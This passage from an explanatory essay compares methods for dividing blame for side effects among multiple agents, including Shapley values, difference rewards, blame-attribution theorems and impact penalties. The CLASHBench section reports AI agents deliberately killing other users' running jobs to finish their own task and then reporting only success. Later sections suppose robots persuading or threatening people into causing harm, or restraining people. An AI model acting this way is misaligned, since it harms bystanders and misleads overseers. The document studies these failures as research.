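Penalising absolute change from a baseline can discourage improvements, as it did with option A in the previous section. Counting only increases in harm can do the same if each place is counted separately. Suppose a pallet is delaying people in the east aisle by 7 minutes. Cart 1 can clear it, but this would delay people in the west aisle by 2 minutes, so the total delay would fall by 5 minutes. A truncated penalty, which counts only increases in each aisle, is 2 for clearing the pallet and 0 for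 leaving it, so the cart learns to leave it.

| Penalty | Factored? | Learnable? |
|---|---|---|
| The whole shared penalty for everyone | Yes | Poorly, in a large team |
| An equal share of it | Yes | Just as poorly, because dividing by the number of agents scales the signal and the noise alike |
| Difference penalty | Yes, for a single move | Better, but there is no signal when three carts block the corridor |
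| RECON share | Not always | Very, once attached to the agent's own state |
| Increases above a baseline | Not always | Depends on whether the baseline includes the other agents' actions |
| Absolute change from a baseline | No | As above |

With an equal split, a cart still makes the right choice between two actions that are equally good for its task, but it puts far too little weight on harm when one action is better for the task. If 100 carts split the 12 minutes equally, each is penalized 0.12 minutes, so a cart whose task reward is worth 3 minutes will enter the corridor anyway. The next section covers whether any complete division can avoid this problem.

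### Splitting by influence

*SafeDiSTL* (Zheng, Singh and Mangharam, 2026) shows how an equal split can fail even when robots share a goal. In its example, three robots are pushing a large payload that is about to hit an obstacle. One needs to push sideways while the other two keep pushing forward. If all three receive the same penalty, their corrections conflict and the payload gets stuck.

SafeDiSTL first writes the safety rule as a formula that measures how badly the team breaks it, for example how far a payload overlaps an obstacle. The penalty for an episode is its worst violation. The method penalizes a step only when its violation exceeds the previous worst, and only by the difference. If the overlap is 2, then 1, then 5, the step penalties are 2, 0 and 3, which add up to 5.

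The method then divides each charge among the robots in proportion to their influence, meaning how much a small change in each robot's action would have altered the safety measure over the whole episode. If the three robots' influences at the last step are 3, 1 and 1, they receive 60%, 20% and 20% of the charge.

The weights measure the size of an influence but not its direction, which Zheng and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. A robot pushing the payload away from the obstacle can have as much influence as one pushing it in, and would then get the same share of the penalty. That would be a serious fault in a report on the accident, but it matters less in training, where the robots can still discover which way to push by trying different actions. The weights help mainly by sending the training signal to the robots whose actions matter.

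With one obstacle, robots using SafeDiSTL reached the goal without touching the obstacle in 35.6% of episodes, compared with 7.0% for MAPPO-L, which gives every robot the same cost. With three obstacles, both methods usually failed, succeeding in only 3.5% and 2.2% of episodes. In a traffic-control task, SafeDiSTL kept 71.4% of the throughput achieved without a safety penalty, while MAPPO-L kept 42.5%. Both overloaded the centre at similarly low rates. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of splitting the penalty, because MAPPO-L also used a different cost that counted violations at every step.

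### Keeping the penalty in the group

It is also possible to leave a joint penalty undivided and have the agents involved decide together. Choudhury, Saisubramanian and colleagues (2024), in *Minimizing Negative Side Effects in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems Using Distributed Coordination*, assume that the total penalty is a sum over small groups of neighbours:

R(s, a) = Σ Rₗ(sₗ, aₗ)

Each l is a group, such as the two robots that work beside the same corridor. One member of the group keeps a table of the future harm that each combination of the group's actions leads to. Before every move, each robot rules out actions that would reduce its task performance too much. The robots then exchange messages to find the combination of remaining actions with the least expected harm.

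In the two-cart corridor, this lets the carts agree that one will enter and the other will wait, without deciding who would have been to blame. Separate penalties can't easily produce that agreement, because two identical carts with identical penalties may both enter or both wait.

Choudhury and colleagues tested the method with teams of four to seven agents. In one task, robots pushed boxes over floors that became noisy when neighbours pushed at the same time. With six robots, coordination removed about 60% of the side effects, and splitting each group's penalty equally removed about 50%. The equal split therefore worked fairly well here, unlike in the payload illustration, but it reduced the robots' task performance more. In another experiment with six robots, they used on average 9.47% of their permitted task loss under the equal split and 2.57% with coordination.

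A third method used an oracle, a program assumed to give the correct penalty for each robot. It usually sacrificed less task performance than the other two methods but left more side effects, and Choudhury and colleagues note that such an oracle would be hard to build because the harm comes from the robots' interaction. Coordination requires someone to supply the list of groups in advance. If a robot joins the corridor from a part of the warehouse that isn't on the list, no table covers its effect on the others.

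### Considerate rewards

Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022), in *Be Considerate*, start from the people affected. They train a single agent and treat everyone else as part of the environment, with fixed habits, because in many real settings an AI can't make people cooperate. When the agent finishes its task, its reward includes an estimate of how well others can do from the state it leaves behind:

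final reward = α₁ · (own reward) + γ · α₂ · Σ P(V) · V(s′)

Here s′ is the final state, γ is the discount factor, each V is one possibility for how much others value that state, and P(V) is its probability. The "caring coefficients" α₁ and α₂ weight the agent's own reward and other people's prospects, respectively.

In one simulated kitchen, cooking leaves traces of peanut. An agent that considers only its own future cooking takes one step to clean up, but the next cook, who has a peanut allergy, still can't use the kitchen. An agent that also considers the next cook takes two steps to disinfect it, so the next cook can use it. Giving more weight to others (a larger α₂) can also lower the average reward. In a workshop simulation, an agent with a small α₂ returned a shared key with little or no loss of reward to itself, but with a large α₂ it carried materials for the next agent, which lowered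 the two agents' average reward.

A truncated version of the reward replaces V(s′) with the smaller of V(s′) and V(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state, so it gives no credit for leaving people better off than they were. In one example, six agents want to use the same doll, and the first agent could leave it closer to most of the others. Under the truncated reward, the first agent leaves the doll where it was, because moving it would make things worse for agent 6. If a single V instead describes the combined welfare of several people, a gain for one can cancel a loss for another. In an earlier version of the work, Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021) warn that the agent may then cause harm and do just enough good to make up for it.

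The 2021 version also covers agents that act at the same time, by adding the others' expected rewards to the learning agent's own at every step. With equal caring coefficients, the agent maximises the sum of all agents' rewards, given what the others do. This combined reward is factored for that sum, but it doesn't divide the penalty among the agents, so if both carts used it, each would count the full 12 minutes.

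Rustagi and Saisubramanian object that considerate rewards can't prevent side effects that require several agents to change their policies, since each agent treats the others as fixed. In their two-robot test, considerate rewards did worse than no penalty. They attribute this to the joint penalty being smaller with fewer agents, which made each robot less cautious.

### Who measures the harm?

All four methods require someone to have already measured the harm. RECON's monitor has a model of the side effects and their penalties, which its designers supply or it learns from human feedback. It must also observe the robots' joint state and calculate the penalty for states that never occurred. SafeDiSTL needs a formula for the violation and a simulator that can trace the effect of a small change in any robot's action.

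Choudhury and colleagues learn the penalty from people, who approve or disapprove of examples of the robots' joint behaviour. They assume that this feedback is perfect, that their model generalises it correctly, and that side effects appear immediately. A supervisor's feedback could be perfect in a simulation, but a warehouse supervisor may never have been stuck behind the carts, and so may approve of behaviour that blocks other people.

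Considerate rewards come closest to measuring harm from the affected person's point of view, but they need a good estimate of what that person values. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong estimate could lead the agent to do harm, and that different people's rewards may be on very different scales. Losing 12 minutes may matter far more to someone who needs an ambulance than to someone getting coffee.

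None of the calculations for dividing the harm can correct a measurement error. If people lose 40 minutes because of the carts but the monitor records 12, RECON's shares will still add up to 12.

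## Can one rule divide all the blame and still reward better behaviour?

RECON and the Shapley value both divide the harm completely. No method that does this can also make every cart take full account of the harm it adds. For two carts in the corridor, that would take penalties totalling 24 minutes, but dividing the harm completely gives a total of only 12. If a cart that stays out gets no penalty, at least one cart gets a penalty of 6 minutes or less for entering. That cart will enter whenever its trip is worth more than 6 minutes, even though people lose 12 minutes.

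A weaker requirement is that an agent's blame should not rise when it behaves better. Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that no rule can meet even this requirement if it also divides all the blame and satisfies two other conditions that seem hard to give up.

### Blame as a share of lost performance

In their framework, the total to divide is the gap between the best the team could do and what it actually does:

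Δ = J(best joint policy) − J(actual joint policy)

J is the team's expected total reward, with later rewards counting slightly less. Because J is an average over everything that might happen, the blame is for the agents' policies, not for one incident. For any group S, Δ(S) is how much the group could improve J by changing its own members' policies while everybody else carried on as before. A blame method turns these numbers into a score of zero or more for each agent, and it may have some of these properties:

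- Efficiency: the scores add up to exactly Δ.
- Validity: the scores add up to no more than Δ.
- Symmetry: two agents get the same blame if swapping one for the other never changes how much a group could improve.
- Invariance: an agent gets no blame if adding it to a group never increases how much the group could improve. This is the null player condition applied to blame.
- Performance monotonicity: if an agent changes its policy and the team does as well as before or better, with the others' policies fixed, that agent's blame does not rise.

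Comparing people with the best possible joint performance can give strange results. Triantafyllou and colleagues describe a crash in which one driver runs a stop sign, but nothing else that driver could have done would have prevented the collision. The other driver was keeping to the speed limit and would probably have avoided the crash by speeding. A method based only on outcomes gives more blame to the driver who obeyed the law. Triantafyllou and colleagues accept this objection and suggest using such methods alongside judgements about who broke the rules.

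### Why the properties conflict

The theorem is that no method has efficiency, symmetry, invariance and performance monotonicity together. The proof needs only two agents, who each choose 0, 1 or 2 and then receive one of these team rewards:

| | Agent 2 chooses 0 | Agent 2 chooses 1 | Agent 2 chooses 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 chooses 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 2 |
| Agent 1 chooses 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
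| Agent 1 chooses 2 | 2 | 0.9 | 2 |

Suppose both agents choose 0. The team gets 0 when it could have had 2, so the gap is 2. Either agent could close it alone by switching to 2, so symmetry requires equal blame. Efficiency requires the blame to add up to the gap, so each agent gets 1.

Now agent 1 switches to 1 while agent 2 stays at 0. The team's reward rises to 0.9 and the gap shrinks to 1.1. But the team now gets 0.9 whatever agent 2 does, so agent 2 gets no blame by invariance, and agent 1 gets all 1.1 by efficiency. Agent 1's blame has risen from 1 to 1.1 even though it improved the result.

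When Cart 1 moved from the wide spot to the narrow one, its blame under RECON rose for the same reason. Shapley shares of the same gap give an even worse result in that example. Cart 1's share rises from 0.5 minutes at the wide spot to 2.5 at the narrow one, although the total harm falls from 6 to 5.

### What each method gives up

The theorem does not rule out the marginal contribution method, which gives up efficiency but has the other three properties. The method sets each agent's blame to the improvement that agent could make alone, which is a difference reward with the agent's best alternative as the default.

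Max-efficient rationality assigns as much total blame as possible without blaming any group for more than it could have fixed by itself. The Banzhaf index, which weights all groups equally, isn't efficient either and can blame the agents for more than the whole gap.

Triantafyllou and colleagues also propose a new method, average participation. It calls an agent pivotal if adding it to at least one group increases how much the group could improve. A pivotal agent's blame is

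βᵢ = 1/(2ⁿ − 1) · Σ Δ(S) / (number of pivotal agents in S)

where the sum runs over every group S that includes agent i. In other words, it takes each group's possible improvement, splits it equally among the pivotal members, and averages over all the groups. Agents who are not pivotal get 0.

Here is how much blame the methods would assign in total when carts block the corridor and cause a harm of 12.

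| Method | Two carts | Three carts | Performance monotonicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal contribution | 24 | 0 | yes |
| Max-efficient rationality | 12 | 0 | not guaranteed |
| Banzhaf index | 12 | 18 | not guaranteed |
| Shapley value | 12 | 12 | not guaranteed |
| Average participation | 12 | 6.9 | a weaker version |

Average participation assigns only 6.9 minutes to three carts because no cart could have saved time alone. The three pairs and the trio could each have saved 12 minutes. That adds up to 48 minutes, which averages 6.9 over the seven possible groups.

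Average participation uses only groups that include agent i. The best result such a group could reach doesn't depend on what agent i does now, so when agent i helps the team, the improvement still available to each of these groups shrinks by the same amount. The Shapley value also subtracts what groups without agent i could achieve, which depends on agent i's current behaviour.

The weaker guarantee covers only changes that leave the same agents pivotal. In the two-agent example, agent 1's blame under average participation falls from 1 to 0.73, as we would want. But if we replace every 0.9 in the table with 0.1, agent 1's blame rises from 1 to 1.27, because agent 2 is no longer pivotal and the gap has hardly shrunk.

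### An agent that can override another

Triantafyllou and colleagues tested performance monotonicity on an 8 × 8 grid where two agents control a single piece. Agent 1 chooses the moves, but some of its choices rest on wrong information about which squares carry penalties. Agent 2 can override agent 1 at any step, and the piece then makes a correct move, but each override carries a penalty of 0.05. The worst squares carry a penalty of 0.5.

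Agent 2 decides when to override by estimating how reliable agent 1 is, and the experiment varied this estimate. When the estimate is correct, agent 2 does the best it can for the team, so its blame ought to be lowest. This was true under marginal contribution and average participation, but under the Shapley value and the Banzhaf index, which are identical for two agents, agent 2 could get less blame by acting on a false estimate.

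An example with one square shows how this can happen. Suppose agent 1 has a 15% chance of moving onto a square with a penalty of 0.5, leaving aside the small penalties for ordinary squares.

| | Agent 2 overrides | Agent 2 does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Team's expected loss | 0.05 | 0.075 |
| Agent 2's blame, marginal contribution | 0 | 0.025 |
| Agent 2's blame, Shapley value | 0.025 | 0.0125 |

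Overriding is better for the team but doubles agent 2's Shapley blame. Half of the Shapley calculation is done as if agent 1 were already perfect, in which case the override wastes 0.05. That would be a poor way to assess a safety monitor, which exists because the agents it watches make mistakes.

### When no agent can fix the problem alone

The other experiment had four agents moving along a graph with an upper and a lower level. At almost every step, the team gained 1 if enough agents chose the lower level and lost 1 otherwise. All four always chose the upper level. The agents counted for 1, 2, 3 and 4 points, and by raising the number of points required, the researchers made it necessary for at least one, two, three or all four agents to change. The points and thresholds in the paper imply these totals, as percentages of the gap:

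| Fewest agents who must change | Marginal contribution | Max-efficient rationality | Banzhaf index | Average participation | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 100 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 125 | 33 | 100 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 75 | 13 | 100 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 7 | 100 |

Marginal contribution assigns all four agents blame for the entire gap when one agent is enough, but assigns no blame when the solution takes two. The Shapley value always assigns the full amount and separates the agents sensibly. In the second row, agent 4 gets 58% of the blame, agent 3 gets 25%, and agents 1 and 2 get 8% each.

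Average participation never assigns them more than the whole gap, but it leaves 93% of the gap unassigned when all four agents must change. This is a serious weakness here because joint side effects often need several agents to change at once.

### Blame when the record is incomplete

So far we have assumed that an investigator knows each agent's policy exactly. In practice, the investigator might have only a limited record of what the agents did, and a range of policies could be consistent with it.

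The obvious approach is to estimate the agents' policies and calculate blame from the estimates. In the experiments, this typically gave an agent too much blame, and the excess grew with the uncertainty about the policies. A more careful approach uses the plausible policies under which the team did best and divides the smaller performance gap that results. The total blame is then never too large, but one agent can still get more than it should.

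Triantafyllou and colleagues define Blackstone consistency, named after the jurist William Blackstone's view that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. A method has this property if it never gives an agent more blame when the investigator is uncertain about the agents' policies than it would if the investigator knew them all. To achieve this, we take each agent separately, calculate its blame under every plausible set of policies, and keep the lowest figure.

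Suppose the corridor camera shows two carts blocking the way. One is certainly cart 1, but the other could be cart 2 or cart 3. The Shapley shares are 6, 6 and 0 if it was cart 2, and 6, 0 and 6 if it was cart 3. Taking each cart's lowest share gives 6, 0 and 0, which leaves half the harm unassigned even though we know a second cart was there.

The experiments showed the same pattern. The Blackstone-consistent Shapley value never gave any agent too much blame, but the total blame it assigned fell as uncertainty grew. The cautious versions of marginal contribution and max-efficient rationality assigned no blame at all, even when uncertainty was small. Average participation stayed closest to what it would have assigned with full information, though it assigned less in total than the Shapley value did.

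Triantafyllou and colleagues warn that too little blame can encourage bad behaviour. Blaming agents too little could also reward poor record-keeping, since explanations that favour a company's carts are harder to rule out if the carts keep no logs.

### Shares that nobody wants to escape

Economists and computer scientists have studied a closely related problem, in which self-interested agents choose which resources to use and a rule splits each resource's cost among its users. These researchers want the rule to guarantee an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no agent would gain by changing only its own.

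Suppose two carts can each use a shared aisle or take a separate route. The aisle delays people by 11 minutes whether one cart uses it or both do. Cart 1's separate route delays people by 10 minutes, and cart 2's by 5. The best arrangement is for both carts to use the aisle, which causes 11 minutes of delay instead of the 15 caused by both taking separate routes.

If each cart's penalty is its marginal contribution, both penalties are 0 in the aisle, because the other cart would cause the 11 minutes anyway. Neither cart can lower its penalty by leaving, but neither is penalised for the delay. If the penalties are Shapley shares instead, each cart's penalty is 5.5 in the aisle. Cart 2 leaves for its own route, where its penalty is 5. Cart 1's penalty in the aisle would then be the full 11, so it leaves too and its penalty is 10. In the only equilibrium, people lose 15 minutes.

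*Potential Games are Necessary to Ensure Pure Nash Equilibria* (Gopalakrishnan, Marden and Wierman, 2014) shows that assigning each agent its marginal contribution guarantees an equilibrium. The best joint arrangement is always an equilibrium, though there may be worse ones. But the shares of blame need not add up to the total. If they must, the only rules that guarantee an equilibrium in every game the paper considers are generalised weighted Shapley values.

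A weighted Shapley value divides the blame for each simple joint harm in proportion to fixed weights. With weights of 2 and 1, two carts blocking the corridor would be assigned 8 and 4 units of blame. The generalised version also allows priority classes, where only the members of the highest class involved are blamed, so the split could be 12 and 0. A designer therefore has some freedom over who is blamed, but has to fix the weights in advance and use the same ones everywhere. The weights also don't remove the inefficiency. For some kinds of resource, every choice of weights has games in which even the best equilibrium achieves only half the possible welfare.

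Gopalakrishnan and colleagues also prove an equivalence that explains where Shapley shares go wrong as incentives. Penalising an agent by its Shapley share gives it the same incentives as penalising it by its marginal contribution to a modified total, in which each simple joint harm is divided by the number of agents it takes to cause it. In the corridor, each pair's simple harm of 12 becomes 6, and the trio's −24 becomes −8. Carts penalised by Shapley shares therefore behave as if a blockage delayed people by 6 minutes with two carts and 18 − 8 = 10 minutes with three, when the real delay is 12 minutes in both cases. In the shared aisle, the modified total overstates the harm. Two carts there count as 16.5 minutes instead of 11, which is why the separate routes look better at 15.

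### How donors count their impact

The same choice has divided people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited money and time. Its members often measure a donation by its counterfactual impact, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the donation.

Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, argues for Shapley shares instead. In one of his examples, Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. Together they can fund a $2,000 project that produces 15 units of good, or they can each fund a separate $1,000 project that produces 10. The joint project needs both donations, so each donor's counterfactual impact is 15, compared with 10 for a separate project. If they maximise counterfactual impact, they fund the joint project and produce 15 units in total instead of 20. Each donor's Shapley share of the joint project is only 7.5, so donors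 who maximise their shares choose the separate projects.

But suppose Bob has already paid for his half of the joint project. Alice can now add 15 units or 10, and if she counts only half of the 15, she will choose the 10. *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* (2026) makes the same point with a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Four people can save 100 lives, but only if all four take part, and one of them could instead save 50 lives alone. An equal share of the joint rescue is 25 lives, so dividing the credit equally favours the solo rescue. But if the other three are going to the joint rescue anyway, acting alone means 50 people survive instead of 100.

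The same post argues that apparent counterexamples to counterfactual reasoning disappear once we predict other people's reactions correctly. If Bob would also switch to a separate project when Alice did, her switch would raise the total from 15 to 20, so switching is the right choice under counterfactual reasoning. This is correct, but it doesn't help if Alice and Bob each assume the other's donation is fixed. Neither will then switch first, just as no single cart gains by backing out of the corridor when three are inside.

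In *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals*, David Manheim defends Shapley values for large funders, who adjust their plans to one another year after year. He argues that if each funder takes the others' money as given, they end up trying to make one another pay instead of cooperating.

A calculation in the replies to his post shows what can go wrong when three teams can each try to develop a vaccine. Each attempt costs 2 and has an independent 50% chance of success, and having at least one vaccine is worth 8.

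| Teams that try | Expected benefit | Cost | Net value | Added by the last team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 7 | 6 | 1 | −1 |

With three teams, each team's Shapley share of the net value is 1/3. Because this share is positive, a team with nothing better to do would join, even though the third team makes everyone worse off by 1. A team that looked at its counterfactual impact would stay out. Another reader objected that real teams have other options and would compare their Shapley shares across them. This is fair, but a third team whose other options were worth less than 1/3 would still join, and its attempt would be a waste.

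Manheim eventually agreed that Shapley values were "the wrong tool". He also pointed out that nobody learns how to cooperate from advice to model counterfactuals better.

Much of the disagreement is about what the number is for. People who favour counterfactuals are thinking of one donor choosing what to do next, given what the others will do. People who favour Shapley values are mainly thinking of funders who are still deciding together, or who want to report their results without claiming the same lives more than once. The Effective Altruism Forum's *Shapley values* entry, for instance, recommends the method as a correction for double counting. Sempere wants one number for both purposes, and claims that if everyone maximises their own Shapley value per dollar, the total will be as high as possible. The example of the vaccine teams is a problem for that claim, but not for using Shapley values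 to divide credit afterwards.

In one of Sempere's examples, ten people each recreate GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and make it freely available. The first release does all the damage, which he sets at 10 million units. Each person's counterfactual damage is 0, because the other nine would have released it anyway, while the Shapley value assigns each of them 1 million. Someone deciding whether to become the tenth can reasonably use the 0 if the other nine releases are certain, but it would be a strange answer to give the people harmed, because it attributes none of the damage to anyone.

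Shapley shares also depend on what counts as a single agent. In another of Sempere's examples, an Indian state government vaccinates 3 million people, and a charity's reminders bring in another 500,000. The charity's share is 250,000. If we count the government as ten separate organisations, all of them necessary, the charity's share drops to about 45,000, although nobody has acted differently. Similarly, if a person and an AI system cause a harm that neither would have caused alone, each gets half the blame. If we count the system as ten necessary components, the person gets one eleventh.

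## What fails when the others are strategic, unseen or not on the team?

Donors who compare Shapley values can at least list one another, agree on a goal and look up who paid for what. An AI that shares a building or a computer with strangers may have no agreed score, no full list of the parties and no record of what they did. The strangers may also change their behaviour in response to the AI. Each of these problems undermines the methods in a different way.

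### No agreed score

Two carts block a corridor, and the worker behind them loses 12 minutes. Someone at a desk beside the corridor enjoys the quiet and would have given up 12 minutes of her own time for it. If we add the two effects, the total harm is 0, so the Shapley value and the difference reward both attribute nothing to either cart. If we count only the worker, the Shapley shares of the harm are 6 minutes each and the difference rewards are −12 each. Both formulas work correctly in either case, but they take the total as given, so whoever chooses the total decides whether the worker's loss counts.

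AI agents that share a computer are often scored separately. *CLASHBench* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains 268 cases in which a job is already running and holds something that a new task needs, such as a graphics processor, disk space or a meeting room. The user asks the agent only for the new task. Automatic tests then check whether the new task succeeded and whether the existing job is still healthy. Across 17 language models, the new task succeeded and the existing job failed in 44.5% of runs. The rate ranged from 25.2% to 61.2% across setups.

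In one run, GPT-5.5 had to start a training job on a processor that another program was using. It shut that program down, started the training and reported only that the training was running. This was a complete success by its user's score.

The agents explicitly recognised the conflict in 64.7% of runs, and in 68.5% of those they deliberately interfered with the existing job. When Xie and colleagues added an instruction to avoid affecting existing work, the agents still completed the new task but harmed the existing job in 38.2% of runs. Every case contains a conflict by design, so these figures don't estimate how often such damage happens in ordinary use. They do show that the damage can be common even when attribution is easy. It was easy here because each run had one agent and a job that was healthy when the agent started.

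### A party missing from the list

An investigator who doesn't know about a cart will treat its effects as part of the building. That changes the Shapley shares of the carts on the list, raising them in some cases and lowering them in others.

| What blocked the corridor | Shares with everyone listed | Shares with the last cart unlisted |
|---|---|---|
| Two carts | 6, 6 | 12 |
| Three carts | 4, 4, 4 | 6, 6 |
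| Three carts, the last wide enough to do so alone | 2, 2, 8 | 0, 0 |

To see why, call the missing party j. Since j is always there, the investigator measures the harm from a group S as v(S ∪ {j}) − v({j}), and the remaining shares add up to

v(N) − v({j})

So the listed parties divide all the harm except what j would have done alone. If j does harm only in combination with others, as an ordinary cart does, the listed parties take on j's share as well. If j alone would have done all the damage, they get no share, although they would have had a small one if j had been listed.

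This assumes that the investigator can observe what happens when a listed cart stays out. If the coalition values instead come from a simulation of an otherwise empty corridor, they will show no harm from cart 1 alone. But people lost 12 minutes, so the investigator may conclude that cart 1 is wider than its owner says.

The difference reward doesn't need a list of carts, because it changes only cart 1's action and holds everything else fixed, including any unknown carts. But if the comparison comes from a simulation that omits cart 2, the difference reward will also be wrong.

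Adding the missing party corrects the Shapley shares, but there may always be another party left out, such as the manager who scheduled both deliveries for the same hour.

### Actions nobody saw

Sometimes the list of parties is complete, but nobody recorded what one of them did. For example, if we know only that a cart was in the corridor, a worker was somewhere nearby, and people lost 12 minutes, at least three sequences of events are consistent with those facts.

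| What the worker did | Cart's share | Worker's share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and the cart was wide enough to block the corridor | 12 | 0 |
| Left a pallet that blocked the corridor only in combination with the cart | 6 | 6 |
| Left a pallet that blocked the corridor by itself, beside a harmless cart | 0 | 12 |

The worker's and the cart's shares could each be anything from 0 to 12. When an investigator knows the range of an agent's possible policies, they can take the lowest share consistent with that range. For a stranger, the range covers everything a person might do, so the lowest share is 0 for both parties.

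Watching for longer does not help if the worker is present every day the cart is, because each day's record then fits all three histories. The investigator needs a day when only one of them is present, and even then has to assume that each behaves the same without the other.

Even a complete record of everyone's actions may not show whether the agent's action contributed to a side effect. Suppose a worker steps aside for the cart on half the days when it beeps and half the days when it doesn't. Today the cart beeped, she stayed where she was, and she was stuck for 12 minutes. Her mood alone may decide whether she moves, in which case she would have stayed without the beep too. Or a beep may make her stay and silence make her move on half of all days, with the reverse on the other half. In that case, she would have moved today if the cart had been silent. Both explanations predict the same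 daily records, but the beep's effect is 0 minutes under the first and 12 under the second.

In *Agent-Specific Effects*, Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2023) study how much of an action's effect passes through other agents' responses. They acknowledge that data alone cannot in general identify this amount. Their method assumes noise monotonicity, which roughly means that a hidden factor influencing a person's choice pushes it in the same direction in every circumstance. This assumption fits any pattern of observed behaviour, but it excludes moods that make a person do the opposite of whatever they usually would. The method also assumes that the hidden factors behind different events are independent, which would be false if a bystander interfered unseen at several points.

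A follow-up by Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, suggests calculating bounds when such assumptions fail, although the shares then no longer add up to the total. That would be an honest way to report the worker's share, but she would learn little from bounds of 0 and 12.

The unseen party can also be the AI. Xie and colleagues audited runs in which an agent had deliberately and successfully displaced another job. In 31.9% of them, the agent's final answer reported success without mentioning the conflict or what the agent had done about it, so an investigator who relied on final answers would miss those cases.

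### Answering for what other people choose

Other parties can also react to the attribution rule. If two carts can lure a third into the corridor behind them, each cart's difference penalty falls from 12 to 0 and its Shapley share from 6 to 4. Both rules therefore give the two carts a reason to draw in a third, even though people get through no sooner.

The harder problem is that people react to the AI. Say a robot moves a vase from a high shelf to a low one, and somebody who couldn't reach it before picks it up and breaks it. With the inaction baseline, the robot is penalized for the breakage, so it can lower its penalty by keeping people away from the vase. Researchers who work on impact penalties call an agent clingy if it prevents other people's effects as well as its own.

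We can excuse the robot by assuming that people would have made the same choices if it had done nothing, so their choices cancel out of the comparison. This works when the robot's actions don't change what people can do. It fails for the vase, because the vase would have stayed out of reach if the robot had done nothing. The person couldn't have broken it then, so the breakage again counts against the robot.

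A stepwise baseline does excuse the robot, because the vase is already on the low shelf by the time the person picks it up. (A further condition, that an effect has to actually happen before it counts, protects a robot that knocks a vase off a table and catches it.)

But a robot that is never penalized for other people's choices can act through them. It is penalized for breaking the vase itself, but not for getting someone else to break it through threats or persuasion. An impact penalty can't easily separate these cases from innocent ones. A person can cause a fire by lighting it, by talking a friend into lighting it, or by leaving matches where a stranger finds them, and in each case there would have been no fire without that person.

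Victoria Krakovna questioned whether full responsibility has to make an agent clingy. Locking people in a room is a large effect, so a penalty that counted it might lead the agent to avoid influencing people. It is hard to count "stopped people from having effects" without also giving the agent a reason to offset its own good work. She also suggested a different trade-off, in which the stepwise baseline prevents offsetting but encourages manipulation, while the ordinary inaction baseline prevents manipulation but encourages offsetting. Combining the two might avoid both problems.

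### Would a Shapley share help?

Alex Turner, who described the trade-off, guessed that a solution might need some equivalent of the Shapley value. If full responsibility makes the robot restrain people and no responsibility lets it use them, perhaps it should bear part of the responsibility.

In an invented example, a broken vase counts as a harm of 10. On Monday, the robot leaves the vase within reach of someone who has a 50% chance of breaking it. The robot could lock the door, but it would lose 1 point of task reward. On Tuesday, the vase is in the robot's way, and getting rid of it would gain the robot 7 points. If the robot broke the vase, its net score would be 7 − 10 = −3, but it could persuade someone else to break it.

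Let s be the robot's share of any harm that another person does in response to it. On Monday, leaving the door open has an expected penalty of 5s, so the robot locks the door if s is above 0.2. On Tuesday, persuasion gains the robot 7 − 10s, so it persuades if s is below 0.7.

| Robot's share | Locks the door on Monday | Uses someone on Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| None | no | yes |
| Half (the Shapley value) | yes | yes |
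| All | yes | no |

The Shapley share is half on both days, because the vase breaks only if the robot and the person both act. This share weakens both incentives but removes neither, so this robot misbehaves on both days. If the robot lost 4 points instead of 1 by locking the door, any share between 0.7 and 0.8 would prevent both kinds of behaviour. The Shapley formula would still give a half, because it doesn't depend on what the robot stands to gain.

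A robot that leaves a vase within someone's reach and one that threatens that person until they break it can produce the same coalition values. Symmetry then requires the same split in both cases, whatever numbers we choose, although most people would judge the two robots very differently. We could treat the threatened person as the robot's instrument and remove them from the list of players, which would give the robot all 10. But we would first have to decide which kinds of influence make a person an instrument, which is the question we started with.

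The person's half of the penalty is also not used to train anyone. In a team, each member learns from its own share, but here only the robot is in training, so its developer has in effect halved the penalty for the harm.

No published experiment seems to have trained an agent on such a share and checked whether it still restrained or used people. The closest work is by Triantafyllou and colleagues (2024), who analyse a run after it has finished. They work out how the outcome would have changed if one agent had acted differently at one step, and separate the part of that effect that passes through the agents' later actions. They then divide this part among the agents by Shapley value. A group's value is the effect on the outcome when its members take the actions they would have taken after the change and everyone else repeats what they really did.

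One test simulated sepsis treatment, with an AI recommending treatments and a clinician able to override them. It used 8,728 alternative actions, selected from 600 failed treatments, that would very probably have saved the patient. The AI's and the clinician's separately measured effects differed from their joint effect by up to 95%, while their Shapley shares always added up to it. The clinician's share fell to zero as the clinician came to trust the AI completely, which makes sense because the clinician then never overrode it.

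Another of their experiments is less encouraging for Turner's guess. A language model planned for and instructed two agents that carried objects around a grid. The researchers changed which object one carrier picked up, and the planner responded by sending that carrier to a different destination. The method attributed all of the effect that passed through the agents to the carrier and none to the planner. This follows from the method, because the carrier's actions already reflect the new instruction, so adding the planner to a group changes nothing. An agent that acts only by telling others what to do would always get a share of zero, so a robot could get somebody else to break the vase and be assigned none of the effect.

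### Measuring each party's loss separately

It may not be necessary to divide the blame. A developer could compare how each affected person fares with and without the AI, and train the AI to avoid making anyone worse off, which requires no combined score or shares of blame.

The bystander experiments by Yang and colleagues measure harm in this way. They use a quantity called empowerment, which is how much a person's actions determine where that person ends up (formally, the mutual information between the actions and the later state). If a person can move in four directions and each leads to a different square, one move gives 2 bits of empowerment. If boxes block two of the directions, so that trying either leaves the person in place, the figure drops to 1.5 bits. If the person can't move at all, it is 0. The harm to the bystander is

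D = (bystander's empowerment with a reference assistant) − (bystander's empowerment with the trained assistant)

added up over the episode, with later steps counting slightly less. The reference assistant acts at random.

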